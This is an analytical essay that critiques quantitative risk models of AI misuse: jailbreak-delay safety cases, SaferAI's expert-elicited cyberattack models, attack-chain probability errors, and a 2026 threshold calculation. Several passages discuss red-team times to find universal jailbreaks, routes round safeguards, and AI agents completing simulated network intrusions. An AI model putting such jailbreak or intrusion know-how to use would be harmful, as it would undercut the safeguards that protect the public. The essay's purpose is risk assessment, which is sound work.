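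Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and each has a 10% chance of success if the attacker gets past the safeguards and no chance otherwise. In one case, each attacker separately has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. In the other, there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone. The expected number of successes is 0.2 in both. With separate jailbreaks, there is an 18% chance of at least one success and a 1.7% chance of two or more. With a shared one, the figures are 8.8% and 6.1%. Assuming independence is therefore cautious if the first success does all the damage, but it understates the risk of more than one successful attack in a year.

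The safety case models shared jailbreaks in a separate simulation. It draws random start dates for the attempts, then removes the safeguards' effect for everyone on a chosen day. With example inputs, expected harm takes three months to rise above the developer's limit. Clymer and colleagues use this to defend giving the developer one month to respond. The simulation varies the start dates but keeps the success curves, number of attempts and damage fixed, so it does not show how the three months would change if those estimates were wrong. It also gives everyone the same success curve, although skilled novices who needed only a few weeks of help could finish well before the average suggests.

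How quickly a jailbreak spreads is partly measurable. Anthropic's draft scale gives the highest score for "discoverability" to techniques that are already public and zero to those that take months of specialist work or that a trusted person has reported and kept confidential.

### Choosing cautious inputs

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They write that some of its six main assumptions are false but that all "can be made conservative". This is a reasonable defence for a single estimate of harm. A modeller who suspected that only skilled people persist could use the skilled group's success curve for everyone. In the earlier example, this gives the correct baseline of 0.09, which would be too high if unskilled people persisted as well.

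Choosing a cautious assumption is less straightforward for uplift, which is a difference between two estimates. Raising the success rate without AI makes the uplift smaller. The cautious choice is therefore the group that gains most from AI, here the unskilled, which gives an uplift of 0.07. If only the skilled persist, that is seven times the true figure of 0.01. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

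The developer could avoid much of the problem by dividing novices into a few groups, giving each its own patience, success curve and delay, and adding up the expected harm across groups. The red-team exercise already records a separate delay for each member, but information about which kinds of novice persist would be much harder to get.

### Measured delays and later safety arguments

Experts still get past safeguards quickly compared with how long attempts last in the safety case's model. The UK government reports that the time the AI Security Institute's red team needed to find a *universal jailbreak* (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team under Xander Davies, a co-author of the safety case, took about six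 hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Six hours would make almost no difference to an attacker with two weeks to spend, let alone a year. If everyone could do what Davies's team did, and the jailbreak kept working, the model would give nearly the same risk with safeguards as without them. The case for safeguards therefore depends on novices being much slower than these experts, or on the developer repeatedly finding and fixing the jailbreaks. A 40-fold increase for experts does not show how much longer a novice would take.

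Other evaluations record similar information without converting it into an estimate of risk. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-team members report how long they spent developing each jailbreak, and the evaluators count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets good enough answers to more than five of eight test questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for two kinds of attacker. A "smart" attacker tries each candidate on a small sample before testing it fully, while a "blind" one tests every candidate in full. Comparing the two estimates shows how much an attacker's strategy can affect the cost. For some combinations of model and type of harm, no candidate worked, and the evaluators report only that the cost would probably be at least $14,200. A novice, as Clymer and colleagues define the term, could have twice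 that amount.

Companies now rely on such safeguards, but AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that even the better published plans, from OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of a full valid safety case. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argues in detail for its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, though without a delay curve. It divides the threat by how an attacker might get past the safeguards, for example with a public jailbreak, a private one, a stolen copy of the model or another user's exemption. For each route it discusses openly, it gives reasons to think success is rare or unlikely. It does not combine the routes into a numerical estimate, and concludes that the company's contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible".

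The argument still depends on how long an attacker needs help. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and had earlier predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, although it had been slower than it hoped to fix some jailbreaks it learned of privately. Suppose an attacker needs help on 60 separate days and can get it only when a public jailbreak is available. At the predicted rate, the project would take 300 to 600 days, which would exhaust many people's patience. But if the attacker could get a complete plan in one session, the only delay would be the wait for the next day with a public jailbreak. Anthropic says it cannot be confident whether one session would be enough. It also says it is uncertain about attackers'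 skill, and the two uncertainties are connected because a more skilled person would presumably need fewer sessions.

Another approach is to ask experts for the final risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. A specialist can allow for a link between patience and skill in such a forecast without writing down a curve. But two specialists who both answer 1.5% may have different attackers in mind, and would then disagree about how much a six-month delay would help.

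## SaferAI's cyber models: an interval around the average attacker

SaferAI asks experts to estimate smaller quantities rather than total risk, then combines their answers. Murray and colleagues multiply four estimates (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) to get expected annual damage. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as breaking in, running code and gaining administrator rights.

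In these models, every attacker has full use of the AI system, without safeguards, and defenders stay the same while attackers improve.

### Nine scenarios in five tiers

RAND, a US research organisation, grades cyber operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Murray and colleagues apply the grades to attackers, so an OC3 attacker can mount operations up to OC3. The last column of the table gives their results for the best AI systems of late 2025.

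| Tier | Attackers | Scenario | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and redirected invoices | Largest rise |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | As above | Selling access to company networks | Rise |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
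| OC3 | As above | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| OC3 | As above | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| OC4 | Leading hacking institutions | Sabotage of a smaller power company | Rise |
| OC4 | As above | Sabotage of a major power company | Rise |
| OC5 | A leading state's top cyber unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Fall |

Total risk was again significantly higher with AI that could solve even the hardest test tasks the experts considered. Murray and colleagues conclude that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently get more help from AI than the other group.

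The scenarios could hardly have shown whether AI helps novices more than experts, because no pair keeps the target and method the same and changes the attacker. Two pairs keep the attacker the same and change the size of the target. An amateur's invoice fraud differs from a state's espionage in target and method as well as in the attacker's skill, and Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the mixed results. They also left out combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

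### Ransomware against small firms

The models use separate scenarios for different tiers of attackers. Within a scenario, each factor has one value for the whole group of attackers, with a range around it. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That makes 128 successes and $102 million of damage a year.

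SaferAI arrives at ten groups by starting with about 700 ransomware "affiliates", criminals who use other people's ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. It keeps those that have about ten members, target firms of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. The percentage that meets each condition is a rough estimate, so the range runs from one group to 40. That range reflects uncertainty about how many groups fit the description, not how much the groups differ.

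The range for the ransom works the same way. Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 and the rest pay nothing, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Their range for this average is $50,000 to $400,000, which excludes the 70% of attacks that they assume earn nothing.

### The questions for experts

To estimate how AI would change these numbers, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They used a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The experts covered ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with each level defined by the hardest task the AI could solve in a standard set of hacking tests. For each factor at each level, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contained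 the true value.

This took so much work that the human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the instructions printed with the methodology, Murray and colleagues tell the simulated experts that the chance of completing a step varies between attempts because of the attacker's skill and the target's defences. They ask the experts for "the mean success probability across all these varied attempts", with an interval that expresses confidence in the estimate, "not reflecting variance within a population".

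That defines the interval, but the central estimate is less clearly defined. The main question, a few lines later, is about the "most plausible success rate", which a reader could take to mean the rate for a typical group. In the standard questions, human experts are asked for a "best guess", with no mention of a mean over varied attempts, although Murray and colleagues also intended the experts' intervals to express only uncertainty.

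### What the simulation draws

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for expected annual damage. After many repetitions, the spread of the results reflects both the experts' uncertainty about the expected damage and their disagreements with each other. The simulation does not draw individual attackers or simulate whether an attempt succeeds. A second loop could do this, but the method leaves it out for simplicity.

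Murray and colleagues describe this simulation in two incompatible ways. They correctly explain that all the randomness in the calculation reflects uncertainty about parameters, "not run-to-run outcome variability". But in their list of principles, they say that they combine estimates statistically to capture "the large natural variation of risk outcomes".

The same confusion affects the paper's account of what its results can support. The abstract gives claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", while the introduction gives the example of being "90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed" $1 billion. Only the claim about expected damage follows directly from the simulation.

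### Expected damage and actual damage

The two claims can differ greatly for rare disasters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 0.1 times a year on average, that each success does $10 billion of damage, and that the modeller is 90% sure the rate is between 0.05 and 0.2. The simulation would give a range of $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. No year's damage would fall in that range, since most years would have none and about one in ten would have $10 billion or more.

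Now suppose that AI doubles the rate and both ends of the range. The table compares the two kinds of claim, assuming that successes are independent and that the modeller's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Annual damage above | Chance for expected damage, without AI | Chance for expected damage, with AI | Chance for actual damage, without AI | Chance for actual damage, with AI |
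|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 95% | 10% | 19% |
| $5 billion | under 0.01% | 1.5% | 10% | 19% |
| $15 billion | practically zero | practically zero | 0.6% | 2.3% |

AI raises the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year from 10% to 19%, but a reader who took the simulation's output as a forecast of actual damage would think the chance rises from 50% to 95%. At $5 billion, the same reader would instead dismiss a loss that has a one-in-five chance of happening with AI.

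A modeller could correct this without changing the questions put to experts. If a draw gives λ expected successes a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>. Averaging this chance over all the draws gives the 10% and 19% in the table. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want the probability that harm exceeds some amount, and they correctly label their charts as showing uncertainty about "mean annual total risk".

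The distinction matters much less for ransomware against small firms than for the major power company, where the attackers want to be able to cause billions of dollars of losses with one blackout. With 128 expected ransomware successes a year, luck would usually change the annual number by only about 11 either way, or 9%, which is far smaller than the experts' uncertainty about the average.

Even for ransomware, some variation does not average out over 128 attacks because it affects every attack in a given year. Murray and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. They widened their range for recovery costs partly to allow for such swings, so the range includes some real variation between years as well as their uncertainty about the average.

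### The typical attack and the average attack

Murray and colleagues warn that their estimates cover uncertainty about the mean, "not the full population", and that this probably underestimates total risk when distributions are *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare, extreme cases contribute much of the total. For expected damage, the claim of underestimation is wrong if the experts followed the instructions, because the correct mean already includes the extreme cases. Multiplying that mean by the expected number of successes gives the correct expected damage, however fat the tail. Murray and colleagues put the point better in the cyber paper, saying that means should in principle account for extreme events but that people find these hard to judge.

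The warning is right if experts report a typical value instead of the mean. Suppose damage per attack follows a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

With a median of 1 and σ of 2, the mean is 7.4, so an expert who described the median attack would underestimate expected damage more than sevenfold. The most damaging 1% of attacks would do 37% of all the damage, and someone who had seen 20 attacks would have an 82% chance of having seen none from that 1%. Even a perfect estimate of the mean based on the other 99% would be only 4.7.

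Real ransoms are spread almost as widely. For firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, the mean demand was $1.7 million and the median was $0.33 million, according to the Sophos figures that Murray and colleagues use. A lognormal with that ratio would have a σ of about 1.8. Murray and colleagues noticed the problem in this case, suspected that a later "average" payment of $106,000 was really a median, and scaled it up to $550,000. Without that correction, their ransom figure per successful attack would have been $32,000 instead of $165,000. Their estimated total damage would have fallen by only 16%, because recovery costs are much larger than ransoms.

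Murray and colleagues also recognise that experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value rather than the mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they correct for this by fitting a curve with a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If the limits for the number of ransomware groups were 1 and 40, with a most likely value of 10, the mean would be 13.5. But they treat 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the upper limit lies well beyond 40 and the true mean would be higher than 13.5.

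This correction works only if the expert's best guess is the most likely value *of the mean*. If the expert was thinking of a typical attack, the fitted curve represents uncertainty about the wrong quantity, and asking for a wider range may not help.

### Why AI appears to reduce some risks

The correction also helps explain the two falls in the table of scenarios, for which Murray and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simulated experts expected AI tools of late 2025 to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Second, the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges with AI than the baseline had, which lowered the mean even where they expected little change.

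An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has limits of 1 and 70 and a most likely value of 10, which gives a mean of 18.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely value to 12, with limits of 8 and 20. The mean falls by 32%, to 12.7, even though the expert thinks a higher number of attackers is most likely. Such a result would not show that AI makes states worse at espionage.

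Comparing most likely values would not solve the problem, because the baseline and the estimate with AI are calculated differently. For ransomware against small firms, the baseline of $102 million is the result of multiplying the most likely value of each factor. The figure for AI of late 2025, $103 million, is the most likely value of the total in the simulation of experts' estimates. These methods can give very different results when distributions are skewed. For example, multiplying the most likely chances for the nine technical steps with AI gives an 11% chance of success, but the simulation's most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%.

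The two sets of results with AI are at least comparable with each other. Going from late-2025 AI to AI that solves the hardest test tasks raises the 5th percentile of total damage by a factor of 3.4 (from $9 million to $30 million), the most likely value by a factor of 1.9 (from $103 million to $196 million), and the 95th percentile by a factor of 1.7 (from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion). The increase in expected damage depends on the means, so none of these factors measures it.

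Murray and colleagues use means for their main uplift figures, dividing mean damage with AI by mean baseline damage. Their error bars are harder to interpret because they divide the middle half of the results with AI by a single baseline number. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be five or 15, and AI is certain to double it. With AI, there will be ten or 30 groups. Dividing these by the average baseline of ten gives an apparent uplift of one or three, although the true uplift is two in either case. The modeller is unsure only about the baseline, but the error bar makes this look like uncertainty about the effect of AI.

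### Experts who disagree, or who mean different attackers

The human experts expected AI to raise ransomware damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The human results were also so skewed that at least three-quarters of the draws gave less damage than the mean, so the headline uplift depends heavily on the highest quarter.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

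The experts' ranges did not reliably reflect these disagreements. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average, as someone aware of holding an unusual view might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

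Some of the disagreement was about the attackers themselves. Some experts thought AI would increase the number of groups by bringing in newcomers, while others said the main obstacle for newcomers was being accepted by a ransomware operator, one of which had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. For the step of running malicious code on a victim's computers, some argued that AI could raise the average by helping the weaker OC3 groups, even if it did nothing for the stronger ones. But the weaker groups may carry out fewer attacks. The experts noted that the top eight sellers of access to company networks account for 80% of listings, and thought the pattern was probably similar among ransomware groups.

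This matters because the formula needs the average over attempts, not over groups. Suppose two of the ten groups make 80% of the attempts and complete this step 80% of the time, while the other eight complete it 40% of the time. AI raises the weaker groups to 70% and does nothing for the stronger two. (The success rates are invented.)

| Average taken over | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
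|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 48% | 72% | 1.5 times |
| Attempts | 72% | 78% | 1.08 times |

Two experts could agree on every fact about these ten groups and still give the answers in different rows. The simulation would then treat the gap between their answers as uncertainty about AI's effect, much as Bailar and Bailer's imagined cancer studies seemed to conflict because their participants differed. More discussion might bring the answers closer, but a compromise between them would still be wrong. It would be better to ask separately about the busiest groups and the others, and to ask what share of the attempts each set makes.

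## Attack chains: skill that carries over from step to step

An *attack chain* is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the attack to cause harm. People who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, so the same people tend to succeed at several steps. Multiplying the average success rates for each step could therefore give the wrong answer for the whole attack, even if every expert used the right averages.

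In an invented example, an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are strong and pass each step with probability 0.9, and half are weak and pass each with probability 0.1. Strong attackers complete the chain 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and weak ones almost never do, so the overall success rate is 0.295. Multiplying the average probability of passing each step, 0.5, across all five steps gives 0.031, which is more than nine times too low.

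If S is an attacker's skill and p<sub>i</sub>(S) is the chance of passing step i with that skill, the two calculations are

$$\text{true rate} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i p_i(S)\Big], \qquad \text{product of averages} = \prod_i \mathbb{E}[p_i(S)]$$

For two steps, the true rate exceeds the product by the covariance between the chances of passing them, here 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The error grows with every step, and the product is too low by a factor of 1.6 for two steps, 9.4 for five and 179 for ten. This is a problem because modellers divide attacks into small steps to make each one easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues do this, but they warn that experts may picture a different mechanism at each step, in which case the combined estimates would not describe a coherent attack.

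The product of averages also exaggerates uplift. Suppose AI raises the weak half's chance of success to 0.5 per step and does nothing for the strong half. The average chance per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the product rises from 0.031 to 0.168, an apparent uplift of 5.4 times. But weak attackers now complete the whole chain only 3% of the time, so the actual success rate across both halves rises from 0.295 to 0.311, an uplift of 1.05 times.

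Differences between targets have the same effect, since a poorly defended company is likely to be easy to attack at every step. The error reverses if attackers specialize in different steps. If half of them pass step one with probability 0.9 and step two with probability 0.1, and the other half do the opposite, the product of the averages is 0.25, but each attacker's chance of passing both steps is 0.09.

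### Rates among the attackers who are left

A modeller can make the product exact by calculating each step's success rate only among attackers who passed all the earlier steps. In the example, half of all attackers pass step one. Nine in ten of those who pass are strong, so 82% of the attackers who reach step two pass it, and the proportion of strong attackers keeps rising after that.

| Step | All attackers, without AI | Those who passed earlier steps, without AI | All attackers, with AI | Those who passed earlier steps, with AI |
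|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Product | 0.031 | 0.295 | 0.168 | 0.311 |

With AI, the conditional rates fall at every step after the first, although no attacker has become worse at anything. The rates fall because more weak attackers reach the later steps and pull the average down. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from who is in the group. An expert who assumed that AI could only help would miss it. If they correctly raised the rate for step one to 0.7 but left the other conditional rates unchanged, they would estimate an uplift of 1.4 times instead of 1.05.

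Murray and colleagues did not ask experts how AI would change steps that already had a success rate of at least 85%, because there was little room for improvement. In this example, that rule would keep the last three steps at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. Even if the experts answered correctly for the first two steps, the uplift would be 1.29 times.

It may be easier to calculate the whole chain separately for strong and weak attackers and then average the two results. This gives the same answer as using the conditional rates, without a guess about which attackers will reach step four.

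### What the experts are estimating

SaferAI asks simulated experts for the mean "across all these varied attempts", which could cover every attempt that criminals begin or only those that reach the step in question. In the example, averaging over every attempt gives 0.5 for each step and a product that is far too low. Averaging over only the attempts that reach each step gives the exact answer.

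SaferAI meant the attempts that reach the step. Murray and colleagues say that their estimates are conditional on the success of earlier steps, and in the cyber study they asked experts to condition each step on the one before it. Conditioning on only the previous step is enough if nobody can pass a step without passing all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues give a weaker justification, that the attack fails if any step fails. They add that the order of steps in the model need not match the order in the attack. If attackers in the example could try every step regardless of earlier failures, the success rate at each later step among those who passed the previous one would be 0.82, and the product would be 0.226, about a quarter too low.

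The standard wording for simulated experts does not state that earlier steps have succeeded, although the template has a space for assumptions about each step. An expert who does assume earlier success may still account for only part of what it implies, since success both puts the attacker in a better position and suggests that the attacker is skilled. Murray and colleagues put the chance of collecting a victim's data at 90% without AI, partly because an attacker with administrator rights can read most of it. That reasoning accounts for the attacker's position but not for the tendency of attackers who reach this step to be more skilled.

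Records of real attacks include both effects, because only criminals who have broken in get to try the next step. Nobody has comparable records for future AI systems. A modeller could therefore end up comparing a conditional baseline with unconditional estimates of success with AI. In the example, the modeller would compare 0.295 with 0.168, and AI would seem to reduce the success rate by 43%.

Murray and colleagues describe linking the steps through a shared node for the attacker's skill, but they left this out of their cyber models for simplicity. The omission does not affect the average success rate if the experts' rates really are conditional, but if they are not, nothing else in the model corrects them. They argue that conditioning on the AI's score in hacking tests helps to explain why steps succeed together. The score does explain why all the steps become easier with a better AI system,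 but it cannot separate strong attackers from weak ones, because every attacker in a scenario has the same system. Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from one expert, which keeps an optimistic expert's answers together but does not capture the link between one attacker's abilities.

### Skill within a tier

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts SaferAI's method to propose risk limits that several AI companies could share. It treats skill differently in its cyber and biological models.

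The cyber model defines each step's chance of success as conditional on all the earlier steps, so the product of these chances is exact. But it also has two stated simplifications. It does not condition the rates on the attacker's tier, and it neglects correlation between steps. The second is hard to reconcile with the definition, since properly conditional rates already include the correlation. The most likely explanation is that the rates entered in the model do not fully meet its own definition.

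The biological model conditions on the attacker's tier, from novices with basic scientific training up to state programmes. The argument is that this accounts for the tendency of a team that succeeds at one laboratory stage to succeed at the next. The model does not assign numbers to the stages.

Conditioning on a tier would solve the problem if everyone in the tier were equally skilled. Suppose a modeller sorts the attackers in the five-step example into two tiers of equal size by their qualifications, which are an imperfect guide to skill. Strong attackers make up 80% of the upper tier and 20% of the lower tier. Within each tier, the modeller then multiplies the average step rates together.

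| Tier | Product of averages, without AI | Product of averages, with AI | Apparent uplift | True rate, without AI | True rate, with AI | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.222 | 0.371 | 1.7 times | 0.472 | 0.479 | 1.01 times |
| Lower | 0.0012 | 0.066 | 55 times | 0.118 | 0.143 | 1.2 times |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.218 | 2.0 times | 0.295 | 0.311 | 1.05 times |

Using tiers raises the overall baseline estimate from 0.031 to 0.112, still well below the true value of 0.295. The largest errors are in the lower tier. Its baseline estimate is about 100 times too low because nearly all its successes come from a strong minority that the averages hide. Its estimated uplift is 55-fold, while the true uplift is 1.2-fold. These errors matter because much of the concern about AI misuse is about novices.

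A model can combine tiers with conditional rates. If each stage's success rate within a tier is conditional on success at the earlier stages, multiplying the rates would again give the exact probability that an attacker in that tier completes the chain. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether experts' answers would capture the dependence between stages, and they think this may vary by tier.

### Two estimates of one success rate

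Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance that a skilled criminal group succeeds in taking over a company network. The first, 0.084, is the product of the success rates for seven steps in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms (0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80). The second, 0.60, comes from a test of an *AI agent*, a system that uses an AI model to carry out a long task by itself. In that test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attacks) on which a full attack takes 32 steps.

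These two numbers look more like estimates of different quantities, but Anterola and colleagues describe them as estimates of the same quantity and call the sevenfold gap between them an open modelling question. They use 0.60 in their harm calculations.

The estimate of 0.084 seems to describe human criminals without AI. At least three of its seven rates (0.50, 0.70 and 0.90) match the most likely values Murray and colleagues give for attackers without AI, and SaferAI's baseline for the whole ransomware attack is 6.4%. Some of the gap may therefore be the effect of AI, which the model is supposed to estimate.

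The tasks also differ. On the range, the agent starts with access to the network, so the 0.60 for breaking in does not apply. The range requires the agent to take control of a network, but ransomware criminals must also do damage and extort money, so the final 0.80 arguably does not apply either. Without those two steps, the product rises from 0.084 to 0.174, and the gap shrinks from sevenfold to about 3.4-fold. The hardest steps on the range are also not the ones where SaferAI's experts expected AI to help most. But when Anterola and colleagues varied the rates for the range's two hardest steps, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12.

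Skill that carries over could explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If the seven rates were averages over all attackers, at most 50% could complete the chain, because only half pass the hardest step. Even that would require everyone who passes the hardest step to pass the other six. The 60% seen on the range is higher, though ten runs are too few to tell 50% from 60%.

The 6 successes out of 10 come from repeated runs of one model. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation of the same model found 3 successes in 10. The uncertainty is about how this model performs on one network with a fixed computing budget. The runs do not measure differences between attackers, because no attackers took part.

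The 60% could reflect luck from run to run, in which case trying again helps. Success could also vary between victims. The agent might always succeed on some companies' networks and never on others, and tests on one range would not show this. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the range is "not a direct estimate of operational cybercrime success" and use it as the best public stand-in.

### When an agent supplies the skill

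In the five-step example, AI helped people who still had to carry out each step. If an agent carries out all five steps, the difference between strong and weak attackers matters much less, because the same software does the work for both. The agent then either works for all its users or for none of them.

Suppose 20 people make one attempt each. With ten strong and ten weak attackers working by hand, the expected number of successes is 5.9, and there is about a 0.01% chance that nobody succeeds. Now suppose that all 20 use the same agent, which replaces variability between attackers with uncertainty about the agent. There is a 50% chance that it works against current defences, giving each attempt a 60% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it does not work at all. The expected number of successes is almost the same, at six, but there is a 50% chance that nobody succeeds and a 38% chance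 that more than ten people do, which is practically impossible for the attackers working by hand.

Testing can reduce that uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on a harder range. This range is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

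On this network, success depended almost entirely on which model was used. Luck is unlikely to explain the results, since 12 successes in 12 independent runs imply a success rate of at least 74% (again with 95% confidence). Any attacker who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to either newer model would have gone from failure to almost certain success without learning anything.

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute disabled their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More runs under the same conditions would not show how much these advantages mattered, because every run would share them. The 74% figure accounts only for luck on this range. The Institute has also said of its ranges in general that they begin once the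 attacker has access to the network and lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

To use such a result in a risk model, an analyst needs separate estimates of how likely the agent is to work against real, defended networks and, if it does, how likely each attempt is to succeed.

Attackers still differ in some ways. Money seems to matter little for a single attempt, since GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost an estimated $50, well within the $1,000 budget of SaferAI's amateur attacker. But on The Last Ones, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% from a tenfold larger computing budget, with no sign of levelling off, so richer attackers may do better against harder targets. Attackers must also get hold of a capable model without working safeguards, and then turn control of a network into money or damage.

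The size of the error from multiplying averages now depends on these remaining human steps. Suppose that only getting hold of the model depends on personal skill, with the same chances of 0.9 for strong attackers and 0.1 for weak ones, and that the agent then succeeds 60% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, which is correct because skill affects only one step. If profiting from the attack also depends on skill, with the same chances, multiplying the averages gives 0.15, but the true rate is 0.246.

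## New attackers and existing attackers in a 2026 threshold calculation

The examples of attack chains showed how many of a fixed number of attackers would succeed, but AI can also change who tries. Anterola and colleagues allow for this in their cyber model. They estimate that if the public could use an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through its developer's servers, it would lead to $67.9 billion in damage each year, all of it from attempts that nobody would have made without AI.

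### Ten kinds of attack

The calculation starts with an estimate from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten kinds of attack in five tiers of attacker. The tiers run from AT1 (low-skilled people who make huge numbers of attempts) to AT5 (states), and are loosely based on RAND's OC1 to OC5.

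For each kind of attack, let N<sub>0</sub> be the number of attempts a year without AI and h the damage from a success. AI adds attempts equal to a fraction q of N<sub>0</sub>, and a share P<sub>AI</sub> of them succeed:

$$\text{added harm} = q \times N_0 \times P_{\text{AI}} \times h$$

| Tier | Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Success rate | Damage per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Their success rate | Added harm |
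|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 0.10 | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 0.12 | $19.2bn |
| AT1 | Off-the-shelf malware | 20 million | 0.10 | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 0.12 | $7.2bn |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | 0.17 | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 0.20 | $15bn |
| AT2 | Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 0.20 | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 0.30 | $8.25bn |
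| AT3 | Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 0.60 | $12bn |
| AT3 | Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 0.60 | $6bn |
| AT4 | Unknown software flaws | 2,500 | 0.20 | $50 million | $25bn | 5% | 0.01 | $0.06bn |
| AT4 | Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 0.10 | $500 million | $35bn | 5% | 0.01 | $0.18bn |
| AT5 | Critical infrastructure | 60 | 0.10 | $3 billion | $18bn | 2% | 0.002 | $0.01bn |
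| AT5 | National-scale compromise | 12 | 0.10 | $10 billion | $12bn | 2% | 0.001 | under $0.01bn |

The 0.60 in the third tier is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative.

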